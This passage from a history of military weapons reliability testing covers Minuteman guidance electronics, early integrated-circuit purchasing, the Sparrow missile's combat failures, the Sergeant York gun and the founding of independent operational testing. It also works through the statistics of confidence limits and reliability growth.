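These were also only the missiles left after a Soviet attack. Anderson expected the United States to fire second, with perhaps 5 to 10% of its force surviving. It would need to build 4,000 to 8,000 missiles to have 400 left, and 12,000 to 24,000 to have 1,200 left. Anderson put the difference between the two totals at "several thousand", but on his own assumptions it is at least 8,000. He stressed that the figures were illustrations and not a plan.

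The calculation so far assumes SAC knows the true reliability. If it has fired only 20 missiles, a cautious planner will use the lower confidence limit instead of the measured figure. Eight successes in 20 give a measured reliability of 40%, but SAC can be only 90% confident that the true figure is at least 25%. It then needs 11 missiles per target instead of six. For the better missile, with 16 successes in 20, the lower limit is 64%, and SAC needs three missiles per target instead of two.

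For 200 targets, not knowing the worse missile's reliability therefore adds 1,000 missiles to the 1,200 that SAC would otherwise need. More testing would reduce that number. If SAC fired 100 missiles and 40 succeeded, the lower limit on reliability would be about 33%, and eight missiles per target would be enough. With those 80 extra firings, SAC would need 600 fewer surviving missiles, or at least 6,000 fewer in the original force. Anderson called spending too little on such tests "a false economy". But the firings would also have taken time and used up missiles when SAC had very few.

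The numbers rose again for targets that could withstand more blast, to 25 of the worse missile and nine of the better one. Both figures are consistent with an arriving warhead destroying such a target a little under half the time.

Most of Anderson's other figures are right, but the text circulating online contains several errors, some probably from scanning. For example, an upper limit of 41% cannot be correct when the measured reliability is 50%.

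| Anderson's example | Online text | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes in 10, range at 95% confidence | 19–41% | 19–81% |
| 10 successes in 20, range at 80% confidence | 34–64% | 34–66% |
| 16 successes in 20, lower limit at 90% confidence | 65% | 64% |
| Missiles per target at 25% reliability | 10 | 11 |
| Extra missiles per hardened target (25 minus 9) | 10 | 16 |

### Tests without a failure

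Planners often want to know how many successes in a row would show that a weapon is reliable enough. If each firing succeeds with probability *R*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*^*n*. To be confident at level *C* that the reliability is at least *R*, the tester needs a test that a weapon below that standard would pass no more than 1 − *C* of the time. That means *R*^*n* can be at most 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of tests:

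*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*, rounded up.

For 99% reliability at 90% confidence, the required number of tests without a failure is ln 0.1 / ln 0.99, or 229.1, so the weapon has to succeed 230 times in a row.

| Reliability to show | Tests at 80% confidence | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

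By the same formula, five successes in a row, the standard that ended the Golden Ram programme, support a reliability of only about 63% at 90% confidence. This figure assumes the tester decided in advance to fire five missiles and stop. A tester who keeps firing until five in a row succeed will eventually pass almost any missile. One that fails half the time would pass after an average of 62 launches.

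A nuclear warhead usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests, and even nine successes in a row would support a reliability of only about 77%. So designers had to base their confidence mostly on their understanding of the physics.

Good weapons can also fail a test that allows no failures. A missile that is exactly 99% reliable has only a 10% chance of succeeding 230 times in a row, and it would need to be about 99.95% reliable to have a 90% chance of passing. The tester can allow one failure, but then needs 388 firings to support the same claim. The chance that a good weapon fails the test is the maker's risk that AGREE's plans were meant to limit, and it gives a programme office with a deadline a reason to ask for a weaker test.

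The same table applies to wrongful actions, but the acceptable rate is usually far lower. A commander who can aim two missiles at every target may accept 80% reliability, which takes 11 successes to show. Showing that an air-defence battery would fire on fewer than one in 1,000 friendly aircraft takes 2,302 passes by friendly aircraft without a mistake.

### Reliability growth

The formula applies to a finished weapon, but most testing happens while engineers are still changing the design. For example, only two of the first 18 V-2s succeeded. Germany made about 62,000 changes to the missile during some 3,000 development and training launches. By the time it was firing V-2s at London and Antwerp, 75 to 80% worked, according to Carhart.

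In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found a pattern in how equipment becomes more reliable as engineers test and repair it. He plotted the cumulative mean time between failures (total test time divided by total failures) against total test time, with both axes on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. NIST, the US standards institute, says many engineers have since seen the same pattern.

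If *T* is the total test time and *N* the number of failures, a straight line on such a plot means that the cumulative mean time between failures, *T*/*N*, grows in proportion to *T*^*a*, where *a* is the slope. This mean understates how reliable the equipment has become, because it includes early failures whose causes engineers have since removed. *N* grows in proportion to *T*^(1 − *a*), so new failures arrive at a rate of (1 − *a*)*N*/*T*, and the current mean time between failures is the cumulative mean divided by 1 − *a*.

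ReliaWiki's *Duane Linear Regression Examples* gives data for a system that failed twice in its first 200 hours of testing and 11 times in 3,000 hours. Its cumulative mean time between failures rose from 100 hours to 273. Test time grew 15-fold while the mean grew 2.73-fold, so the slope is ln 2.73 / ln 15, or about 0.37. The current mean after 3,000 hours is 273 / (1 − 0.37), or about 430 hours.

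At this slope, doubling the mean time between failures takes about six and a half times as much total testing. Going from 430 hours to 860 would take roughly 16,500 more hours of testing, which is almost two years for one unit running continuously, or ten weeks for ten units, plus the time to make the repairs. Reliability improves much faster early on, and after only 600 hours of testing the system would already have reached about 55% of the mean time between failures it has at 3,000 hours. Because each further month of testing brings a smaller improvement than the last, it is tempting to field a weapon early.

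Duane's line is an empirical pattern, and a new project may not follow it. ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* points out that no underlying theory predicts the slope in advance. A manager who assumes a slope of 0.5 and gets 0.2 will fall far short of the target. Extending the line also assumes that engineers will keep finding and fixing the causes of failures, which they could do for only one in six of the American V-2 failures.

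### What the calculations assume

The calculations for missile firings treat the trials as independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of another. But missiles from the same production batch may share a fault, so ten firings from a good batch reveal little about a bad one. If the two missiles aimed at each of Anderson's targets always worked or failed together, 400 missiles at 80% reliability would destroy about 160 targets instead of 192.

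They also assume a fixed design. If engineers change the design after a failure, the count of successes should strictly start again from zero. Testers under pressure would rather keep the earlier successes, but this is reasonable only if the change introduced no new fault, which is especially hard to rule out after retraining learned software. Duane's model allows the design to change, but it describes only a trend, so the version that goes into service still needs a final test.

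Finally, test conditions have to resemble the conditions of use. *Reliability Demonstration*, from SARS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, says that an existing system may need a new evaluation if it has to operate in a new way or environment. Anderson made the same point about missiles. The Air Force developed them in Florida and demonstrated them in California, but tests in those places did not give SAC a true measure of a missile based in Wyoming. He wanted tests without notice, to put crews under something like the pressure of war, but SAC did not yet have permission to launch from all its operational sites.

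He was right to worry about the crews. Seven months later, SAC's first five attempts at Vandenberg all failed. At 90% confidence, that means a reliability of at most 37%, regardless of how the missile had performed for the engineers who built it.

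## 1958 to 1994: how military buying made electronics reliable, and how that influence ended

Crews had to fuel the Atlas missile before launching it. Minuteman, which the Air Force began developing in 1958, used solid fuel that stayed in the missile for years, so a crew could launch it in about a minute. But its guidance system depended on gyroscopes, spinning devices that sense changes in direction, and these took hours to warm up. The Air Force therefore had to keep much of the electronics running in the silo day and night, possibly for years.

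The electronics on the Air Force's bombers barely lasted 20 hours without a failure, and each Minuteman missile carried thousands of parts that could fail. *Missile Guidance System* lists 9,423 parts in the computer of the first version, Minuteman I: 6,282 diodes, 1,521 transistors, 1,116 capacitors and 504 resistors.

If parts fail at a constant rate and any one failure stops the computer, the computer's failure rate is the sum of its parts' failure rates. For the computer to average one year between failures, the average part would have to last 9,423 years. A maker can't test a single part for that long but can test many copies at once. To show with 90% confidence that the mean time between failures is at least *m*, the copies must run for a combined time of *m* × ln 10, or about 2.3*m*, without a failure. For one type of part, that means running about 21,700 copies for a year, which is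 practical only with a very large order.

### The Autonetics programme

Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that built the Minuteman missile's guidance system, started a programme in late 1959 to obtain components about 100 times as reliable as those then available. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), which reprints a report from September 1960, describes how the programme worked.

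Autonetics proposed to station its own specialists in each supplier's factory to watch the manufacturing, because inspecting only finished parts can miss many defects. A transistor contaminated during assembly may pass inspection and then fail after months of use.

The company also gave each component a serial number and kept a record of its manufacture. When a part failed, engineers could examine it to find the cause, look up how the supplier had made it, and check others from the same batch. They then told the supplier what to correct.

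The paperwork was enormous, and suppliers had to let a customer's employees watch them work and tell them what to change. They had good reason to agree, because the Air Force was going to buy a great many parts. This is an example of buyer leverage, a customer's power to dictate a product's standards by buying a large share of the output.

Few military programmes at the time used that power to demand reliability, even though the AGREE report had given them a way to write it into contracts. The specification for the F-111 aircraft, written in the early 1960s, did not mention reliability (Alexander, 1988, *The Cost and Benefits of Reliability in Military Equipment*).

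Strict control of parts also had a drawback, because an approved list goes out of date. An engineer who worked on a later Minuteman computer recalled that few of the semiconductors on the programme's preferred list suited the new design, according to a history from the VIP Club, a group of retired computer workers.

### The first missiles in their silos

The Air Force put the first Minutemen on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Their guidance systems ran for an average of 600 hours between failures, according to figures that Alexander took from a colleague's files at RAND. This was about 30 times as long as the electronics in the Air Force's bombers had been running, but each missile's guidance system still failed about 15 times a year on average. Each repair took seven days, so the average missile was out of service for 105 days a year.

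In 1963 the Air Force started a programme to fix the guidance. The programme cost $150 million, about half the system's original development cost. The mean time between failures rose to between 9,000 and 10,000 hours, more than a year of continuous running.

Alexander writes that availability, the share of time a missile was ready, rose from 28% to 96%. The 28% is probably an error, because a missile that loses 105 days a year is unavailable about 29% of the time and available about 71%. If availability started at 71%, the programme added about 25 ready missiles for every 100 silos.

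It also saved a lot of money. Each depot repair cost more than $30,000, so 15 repairs cost more than the $300,000 to $400,000 needed to produce a new guidance system. With 800 missiles, roughly the number of Minuteman Is in 1965, cutting repairs from 15 a year to one per missile would have saved more than $330 million a year. At that rate the programme paid for itself in about six months.

Alexander blames haste for the poor start. The Air Force wanted missiles in silos as soon as possible and believed that even unreliable missiles had great military value, so it did not give the developers enough time or money for reliability. In his view, the developers could have done the same work before deployment. He adds that service in the silos helped expose faults that development tests might have missed.

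Minuteman's guidance system was unusually easy to improve after deployment because it ran all the time. Its failures showed up quickly, and the Air Force knew which missiles were out of action. Faults in the W47 warhead had not shown up this way because it sat unused in a submarine.

A hundred guidance systems also accumulated 876,000 running hours a year. If reliability grows along Duane's line with a slope of 0.37, as in the earlier example, a 15-fold improvement takes about 1,500 times as much running time. A programme that had completed 1,000 hours of testing would need a total of 1.5 million. A hundred systems would reach that total in less than two years, compared with about 170 years for a single system.

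The poor start also suggests that better parts alone were not enough. Alexander found that in complex equipment, especially aircraft electronics, reliable components do not guarantee a reliable system, because joining them creates new ways to fail. Titan benefited once engineers had removed those faults from Minuteman. It used most of the Minuteman computer, which early in its use on Titan ran for as long as 27,000 hours between failures.

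Across all his cases, Alexander estimated that doubling reliability added about 20% to development costs and that a five-fold gain added at least 50%. He warned that these estimates were optimistic, because the services tend to start improvement programmes where they expect low costs or large benefits.

### A first customer for integrated circuits

Many failures happened at the connections between parts, so engineers could also make a computer more reliable by using fewer connections. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other components in a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working one in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent for a version that factories could produce in quantity.

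The military wanted smaller electronics but did not plan the integrated circuit. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) notes that Kilby worked without government funding, although he knew the government was interested. The Army, Navy and Air Force were funding their own approaches, and the integrated circuit did not fit any of them. The Army spent $26 million on one of these, the Micromodule Program, between 1957 and 1963.

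The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop integrated circuits. According to War on the Rocks, the company built two equivalent computers with Air Force support, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits.

Private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against them for its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA took a considerable risk by choosing integrated circuits for the prototype of the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Soon afterwards the Air Force took a similar risk by choosing them for Minuteman II, an improved missile with a new guidance system.

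In autumn 1962, Texas Instruments won a contract to develop 13 custom circuits for the Minuteman II missile. The Computer History Museum calls this the industry's first major custom design programme for integrated circuits.

The Apollo computer's designers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built all of its logic from one simple type of circuit. This took more chips, but the suppliers could keep making the same one, and the designers had tens of thousands of identical chips to test. They baked the chips, spun them in a centrifuge and ran them under power to weed out the weak ones. If too many failed, or if a chip failed in a way that testing would not reliably catch, they could reject the whole batch. They also told the supplier what had gone wrong and tracked how quickly each one fixed its faults.

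### How much the government bought

History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* lists annual federal purchases of integrated circuits from 1962 to 1968, using figures from a book edited by the economist Richard Nelson. Slomovic gives the federal share of all semiconductors, including separate transistors and diodes.

| Year | Integrated circuit sales ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Federal share of integrated circuits | Federal share of all semiconductors |
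|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 35% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 28% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 28% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 27% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 27% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 25% |

Accounts of the government's role can differ widely depending on which market share they cite. In 1962 the government bought every integrated circuit sold, but these made up less than 1% of the semiconductor market. The federal figures also include NASA and other civilian agencies, so the military share was smaller, particularly while Apollo was buying heavily. Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest customer by 1965, according to the Computer History Museum.

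Federal purchases grew almost 29-fold over these six years, even as the government's share fell to 37%. Its early orders let manufacturers improve production and lower costs, which made the chips more attractive to other buyers. In 1964, Scientific Data Systems, a new computer company, shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits. The chips would probably have found a commercial market without Minuteman and Apollo, but it would have taken longer, and nobody can say how much longer.

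### Minuteman II and its red lights

Autonetics promised that integrated circuits would make military electronics much more reliable and available. In *The Story of Microelectronics*, which the company published itself, Parks (1966) compared a circuit built from separate parts with an integrated circuit that did the same job. The integrated circuit had one part instead of 36, and 28 connections instead of 234. Parks wrote that no other kind of circuit came close in reliability. She predicted that microelectronics would raise the availability of military aircraft, as far as their electronics were concerned, from between 40 and 50% to about 95%.

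In October 1966 Air Force crews tried three times to test-fire a Minuteman II from its silo at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each time, a red light showed that the missile was unable or unsafe to fire. According to Time, the first fault was in a nozzle-control unit, the second was in a fail-safe arming circuit, and the third was in the guidance system, where engineers traced it to a tiny capacitor. Time reported that the red light was coming on "with disconcerting frequency" in Minuteman IIs.

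Integrated circuits had reduced the number of separate parts, but one bad capacitor could still stop the missile. Three failures in three attempts imply a reliability of at most 54% at 90% confidence, if the attempts were independent. This figure is for the whole missile under the conditions of that test, not for the guidance system, which caused only one of the failures.

All three were failures to function, and the monitoring equipment detected each fault before launch. Like the W47's safety device, the arming circuit was meant to prevent a wrongful action but stopped the weapon from working.

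Members of Congress took up a wider complaint about military electronics in 1969. Richard Stubbing, an analyst at the federal Bureau of the Budget, had studied 13 large aircraft and missile programmes begun since 1955 and found that the electronics in only four reached 75% or more of their specified performance. His study covered radars and other equipment as well as guidance, so it is a poor guide to Minuteman II, but it suggests that better components often failed to produce weapons that worked as promised.

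### How the military lost its leverage

Radack, Cohen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* that the Pentagon was still a major buyer of integrated circuits in the 1970s, but the commercial market was growing much faster. The federal share of all semiconductor sales fell from a peak of 48% in 1960 to 6% by 1973. It recovered to 12% in 1977, when the government spent $536 million, more than twice what it had spent in 1962.

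Military orders were also less attractive to chip makers than their size suggested, and Slomovic lists several reasons. The chips had to work over a wider range of temperatures and withstand more radiation than commercial ones, and makers had to follow a strict and highly specific programme of reliability checks. Order sizes were hard to predict, and makers had to keep supplying the same chip for the life of a weapon, long after commercial customers had moved on to newer products.

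When the military bought most integrated circuits, chipmakers had to accept its terms. By the late 1970s they could refuse and sell to computer makers instead, much as developers of frontier AI models now earn most of their money from customers other than the Pentagon.

The Pentagon tried to regain some influence by paying for research. In 1979, when William Perry was in charge of weapons development, it started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme. The first phase aimed for chips five times as good as the best in any laboratory, and succeeded. The cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Several companies outside the programme were developing similar chips, though more slowly. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) reported that the programme had absorbed almost all of the Pentagon's money for silicon research in the 1980s, and that most of this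 support stopped when the programme ended.

Meanwhile, commercial buyers had found another way to make suppliers improve reliability. In the mid-1960s Boeing chose a navigation system called Carousel for its 747 airliner. A division of General Motors made the system and guaranteed 1,500 hours of operation without a failure, but early units ran for only about 100. The guarantee also made the company responsible for supplying any extra spares, so it had a strong reason to find the faults. It spent $45 million on two rounds of improvements, three times what the Air Force had paid to develop the original system, and reached the guaranteed 1,500 hours. The Air Force later chose an improved Carousel for several of its own aircraft.

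The airlines could rely on a guarantee, without specialists in the factory or a serial number for every resistor, because their aircraft flew every day and quickly produced a count of failures that no one could dispute. A guarantee would have worked less well for a warhead, because its buyer might not discover a fault for years.

### Perry's 1994 memorandum

Perry became defense secretary in February 1994, and in June he signed a memorandum that reversed the Pentagon's usual way of buying equipment. Until then, contracts had often included military specifications that set out in detail how to build and test a product. Perry told the services to specify the performance they needed and leave the method to the maker. If specifying performance was impractical, they were to use a commercial standard. A programme could still require a military specification as a last resort, but only with a waiver.

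The case for the change was strong. Military specifications had worked as long as the Pentagon could make the industry follow them, but it had lost that power. It was paying for special production lines and paperwork while the most advanced chips went to commercial customers first. Those customers also wanted reliable products, and a company that sold millions of identical chips had far more evidence about how they failed than one that made a few thousand for a missile. Perry hoped that military suppliers would adopt the methods of the best commercial firms and that the services would get newer technology sooner.

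The critics were mostly people who needed a small number of parts to work for a long time in harsh conditions, especially in satellites. Technicians could not replace a failed transistor in orbit, and a chip designed for an office computer might not be built to withstand radiation. When several important military and intelligence satellites failed in the early 2000s, reviewers pointed to the loss of the old standards. Critics also regretted the loss of government representatives in factories and of data sharing between companies.

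Some of the same critics also cite pressure to cut costs and schedules, more complex chips, and a shortage of experienced engineers in the government. The consumer market would have kept outgrowing the military one regardless of what Perry signed. The memorandum probably made the problem worse for satellites, but reversing it would not have restored the leverage military buyers had in 1962.

The reforms also weakened reliability work on whole systems. The Pentagon cancelled the military standard that had told contractors how to run a reliability programme, and many projects stopped planning for reliability growth during development. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that this was an important reason why so many new systems did badly in operational tests. Some decline might have happened anyway, since the services were also cutting the staff who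 oversaw testing. But Perry's memorandum did not require the services to stop measuring reliability. Such measurements matter even more when a contract specifies performance rather than method, because the buyer has no other way to know what it is getting.

The space programme later rebuilt some of its controls. Aerospace Corporation's *Parts, Materials, and Processes Control Program for Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2015) updates a document from the late 1990s and sets minimum requirements for rocket parts. It is more flexible than the Minuteman programme was, because engineers can consider how critical a component is to the mission and whether it has a backup.

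## 1965 to 1991: precision weapons and the creation of independent testing

While the Air Force was repairing Minuteman's guidance systems, American aircrews were firing guided missiles in combat over Vietnam. From June 1965 to September 1968, Navy and Air Force pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles and scored about one kill for every ten attempts. In July 1968 the Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why the kill rate was so low. Naval Air Systems Command published his findings in 1969 as the *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review*, usually called the Ault report.

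### Why the Sparrow missed

The main problem was the AIM-7 Sparrow, a missile that homes on radar waves reflected from its target. The fighter has to keep its own radar on the target until the missile arrives, so a fault in either the aircraft or the missile can ruin the shot. Ault divided a Sparrow shot into steps and compared how often each succeeded in factory tests, practice and combat.

| Step | New missiles in production tests | Fleet practice firings in the US | Combat |
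|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and aircraft control system both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew launches it correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

Every step has to succeed, so the bottom figure in each column is the product of those above it. A Phantom fighter could carry four Sparrows. If the shots were independent, a crew that fired all four would have had a 97% chance of at least one success at the production-test rate and a 43% chance at the combat rate.

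The success rate was 44 percentage points lower in combat than in production tests, and 34 points of that drop had already appeared in practice firings at home, so the Navy could have discovered most of the problem without a war. Its production tests focused on the missile and neglected the rest of the system, including the newer Phantoms' control system, which ran for only five to ten hours between failures. At one base, the control system's self-test located the faulty unit only 18% of the time. The missile motors often failed to fire because engineers had adapted a missile designed to slide off a rail to a launcher that ejected it clear of the aircraft.

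Crews also made mistakes in combat, though the equipment made these likely. The designers had expected the Sparrow to attack large bombers flying straight at high altitude. Over Vietnam, crews chased small fighters that turned hard at low altitude, but the computer that calculated when to fire was still set up for bombers. Its display was inside the cockpit, while the crew needed to look outside. The missile took about five seconds to launch after they committed to a shot. Many fighter squadrons also spent much of their time bombing, which left less time to practise air combat.

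In one conclusion, Ault named a design meant for bombers as the main cause, but in another he wrote that poor reliability and maintenance did more harm than design faults. His figures support the second conclusion, since the combat rate would have risen only from 13% to 19% if crews had made no mistakes. But some of the failures he attributed to the equipment may have come from using it against turning fighters.

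He recommended freezing the designs and working on reliability, even if that meant giving up better performance, because years of performance improvements had left reliability as low as before. He also wanted the Navy to delay production of the next Sparrow, the AIM-7F, after seven development flights had revealed several design faults. His report led the Navy to create its Fighter Weapons School, known as TOPGUN. According to the U.S. Air Force, changes to the missiles during the war did little to improve results. The Air Force and Navy later developed a new missile to overcome the Sparrow's faults.

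### Packard and "fly before you buy"

Like the Sparrow, the Air Force's new strike aircraft, the F-111, was a disappointment. The Air Force sent six to Southeast Asia in the spring of 1968 and soon lost three. David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, became deputy secretary of defense in January 1969. Fredrickson (2020) recounts in *The Laird-Packard Way* that Packard blamed the Pentagon's troubles on overly complex designs, too much concurrency and poor management. Programme managers changed jobs too often and had too little authority to trade performance against cost or time.

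Packard's answer was "fly before you buy". The Pentagon would not promise a company a production contract until its aircraft had shown in flight what it could do. In the best-known cases, two companies each built prototypes and the Air Force compared them in flight. These contests produced the A-10 ground-attack aircraft and the F-16 fighter, and the design that lost to the F-16 became the basis of the Navy's F/A-18. In 1971 Packard asked Congress for $67.5 million for 12 prototype programmes and received $12 million for two, one of which was the fighter contest.

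Fredrickson argues that this approach looked slow but gave the Pentagon more choices later, and that the rushed F-111, C-5 and F-14 programmes were disastrous by comparison. He openly admires Packard, and the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a simple fighter is easier to develop than an aircraft as complicated as the F-111. Packard resigned in December 1971, and few of his reforms lasted.

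Packard also changed who did the testing. In July 1970 a panel appointed by President Nixon had found developmental testing sound but operational testing "too infrequent, poorly designed and executed, and generally inadequate". In February 1971 Packard gave each service until the end of June to separate its operational testers from the command that developed its weapons, according to *The Original Director for Test and Evaluation* (Hutchison, 2014). He also set up a Pentagon office to review the services' test plans and results, but placed it under the official responsible for developing weapons. The panel had warned against this arrangement because people responsible for developing a weapon are poor judges of it.

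### Assault Breaker: five tanks in the desert

When William Perry took charge of weapons development in 1977, he wanted to use precision weapons against Soviet tank columns far behind the front. The services already had many of the necessary parts in development, but nobody had connected them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, took this on in a programme called Assault Breaker. Van Atta, Cook and colleagues (2003), in *Transformation and Transition*, a history written for the agency, describe how the system was supposed to work:

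1. An aircraft flying well behind the front would detect moving tanks with its radar.
2. A ground centre would combine its reports with other intelligence and order a missile launch.
3. The aircraft would track the tanks and send the missile corrections in flight.
4. Above the tanks, the missile would release a set of small weapons called submunitions, each of which would look for a tank and attack it.

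DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, approved the system in 1978, although he thought it "fragile" because it depended on many links that nobody had tried in combat. DARPA had companies compete to supply the main parts and tested the parts separately before joining them. One type of submunition, which used very short radio waves to look for tanks, failed in drop tests, and DARPA abandoned it in 1980.

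The final tests took place at White Sands, New Mexico, in late 1982. After several failures, the last missile released five heat-seeking submunitions over five tanks, and each hit a different tank. A rival submunition called Skeet, which fired a slug of copper down at its target, hit nothing in these tests. The tanks were parked, although the plan had called for moving ones. According to Van Atta and colleagues' detailed account, a radar on the ground simulated the aircraft's radar, though their summary mentions an airborne radar.

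By Work's account, this demonstration convinced Soviet planners. It was weak evidence of reliability, because the five submunitions shared a missile, a release point and a seeker design, so their five hits are closer to one independent success than to five. The test did show that the parts could work together, which was what DARPA had set out to learn.

The services never built the complete system. The Army would have had to rely on the Air Force to find its targets, and the missiles would have competed for money with new tanks and F-16s. Each service took the parts it wanted. The radar became the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System (JSTARS), carried on a converted airliner, and the missile work led to the Army's ATACMS. Skeet went into an air-dropped bomb. The Army chose a different submunition over the one that had hit all five tanks. The Air Force wanted a cruise missile instead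 of a ballistic one, but the Pentagon cancelled it after its cost roughly tripled.

DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme with laying the foundation for several weapons "fielded with high success". That description is fair for the radar and the Army missile. But more than 20 years after Fossum approved the programme, JSTARS still could not send new target information to a missile in flight, a capability that had been central to the idea.

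### The F-117

Perry had more success with the F-117, the first stealth combat aircraft. In the 1973 Middle East war, Soviet-built air defences had helped destroy more than 100 Israeli aircraft in 18 days. DARPA asked companies whether they could build an aircraft that would be hard for such defences to detect.

In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, read a translated paper by the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev that explained how to calculate the radar reflection from certain shapes. Overholser realised that if designers built a whole aircraft from those shapes, a computer could predict how visible it would be to radar. Lockheed had a working program in less than six weeks.

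DARPA and the Air Force then paid for two small test aircraft, called Have Blue, to find out whether a real aircraft would be as hard to detect as the calculations predicted. The aircraft had no weapons or pressurised cockpit. The first flew 20 months after Lockheed received the contract. Both crashed, but by the time the second was lost, only two or three planned flights remained and the tests had shown that the idea worked.

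Perry skipped the usual full prototype and asked for an operational aircraft in four years. Harold Brown agreed that money would not limit the pace. Perry chaired a review panel every two months, made the decisions himself, and told the Air Force's manager to report any bureaucratic delays to him. The project was so secret that few outsiders could criticise it, but Perry funded research into detecting stealth aircraft, which provided some independent criticism.

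Lockheed delivered the first F-117 in 1981, and the Air Force had 59 by 1990. This was another case of concurrency, as the aircraft was already in production when operational tests found a variety of problems. Van Atta and colleagues say that officials had expected problems and that they did not disrupt the programme.

### Sergeant York

The Army also tried to field the Sergeant York quickly. This armoured vehicle had two radar-directed 40-millimetre guns to protect troops near the front from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, later studied what went wrong. According to its report, *Sergeant York* (1986), the programme began in February 1977 and the Army wanted the gun in service by October 1983.

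To save time, the Army had two companies compete for 29 months using proven components, with very little government supervision. It then gave their prototypes one short test that combined developmental and operational testing, and chose Ford Aerospace in May 1981. The contract let the Army buy a batch of guns at a fixed price in each of the next three years. The Army had to decide on each batch by a set date, whatever the tests had shown by then, and it had an incentive to buy before the good price expired. It bought the first two batches, 146 guns in total.

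The Sergeant York gun's components were proven, but they did not work well together. GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) warned that the Army had put off important tests until after the production decision. By January 1983, the Army had abandoned its own reliability tests because the prototype it received was unacceptable, according to GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983).

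Dennis Smith, a Republican congressman from Oregon, accused the Army of faking some results, according to Defense Media Network. He complained, among other things, that testers had put radar reflectors on the target drones. The reflectors made the drones easier to find, but using them does not prove fraud, since testers often use reflectors to make a small drone look like a full-sized aircraft on radar.

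The first realistic operational test ended in June 1985, after the gun had entered its fourth year of production. In a separate developmental test that ended the month before, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army checked, or 87%. Based on the operational test, the Army judged the gun significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace. The Pentagon's new independent testing office found it only marginally better than existing weapons, too often out of order, and ineffective in its main job of protecting troops. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the testing office's view and cancelled the programme in August. The Army had received 64 guns, and the government had spent $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser*.

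A warranty made Ford responsible for design faults, which was rare in weapons contracts. But it covered only the specifications in the contract, so it gave no protection against a gun that met most of them and still could not defend troops in battle.

GAO could not separate the effects of the schedule from those of the gun's technical problems. The Sergeant York might have failed on any schedule, but with earlier operational tests the Army could have found that out before ordering 146 of them. The accelerated schedule also saved less time than planned. When Weinberger cancelled the gun, the Army expected to have it in service in March 1987, ten years after the program began, compared with an average of 12 years for seven other large Army systems.

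### Congress creates its own safeguards

Congress had acted before the Sergeant York's final tests. By 1983 its members had seen a series of weapons go into production with little operational testing, and the Pentagon's test office still answered to the official in charge of development. In 1985 GAO reported that the HARM anti-radar missile, the air-launched cruise missile and the B-1B bomber had also entered production with too little operational testing. It added that the summaries sent to Congress had omitted or misrepresented test results.

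In September 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The Pentagon had objected that the services already tested their weapons and that another office would add bureaucracy and delay. The first director, Jack Krings, did not start until 1985, the year of the Sergeant York's final tests.

The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and the director reports directly to the defense secretary rather than to the people developing weapons. The director must approve the operational test plans for major programmes. Before a major programme can enter full production, the director must also report to the secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they showed the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat.

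The director cannot stop production. The secretary has to wait for the report but may proceed even if it is unfavorable, so weapons that missed their reliability thresholds could still enter full production. The law also did not cover the first, smaller production runs. GAO pointed out that some weapons need a similar check before those runs, since the Army had ordered its 146 Sergeant Yorks in early production.

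Hutchison, who worked in the Pentagon's developmental testing office, thinks Congress put the emphasis in the wrong place. He argues that an operational test comes too late to rescue a bad design, and that the attention it received drew effort away from finding faults during development. In 1999 the Pentagon closed its separate office for developmental testing, and Congress restored one ten years later. He admits to being biased, but the Sergeant York case partly supports his argument, because many of the gun's faults were visible in developmental tests. But the Army knew about the faults and bought the gun anyway, so better developmental testing alone would not have prevented the purchase.

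A second law resulted from a dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted to fire anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The Army preferred to test components and estimate the damage with computer models. Burton accused the Army of arranging its early tests to avoid a fire or explosion. The Army eventually fired on loaded vehicles and then changed the Bradley's armour and ammunition storage.

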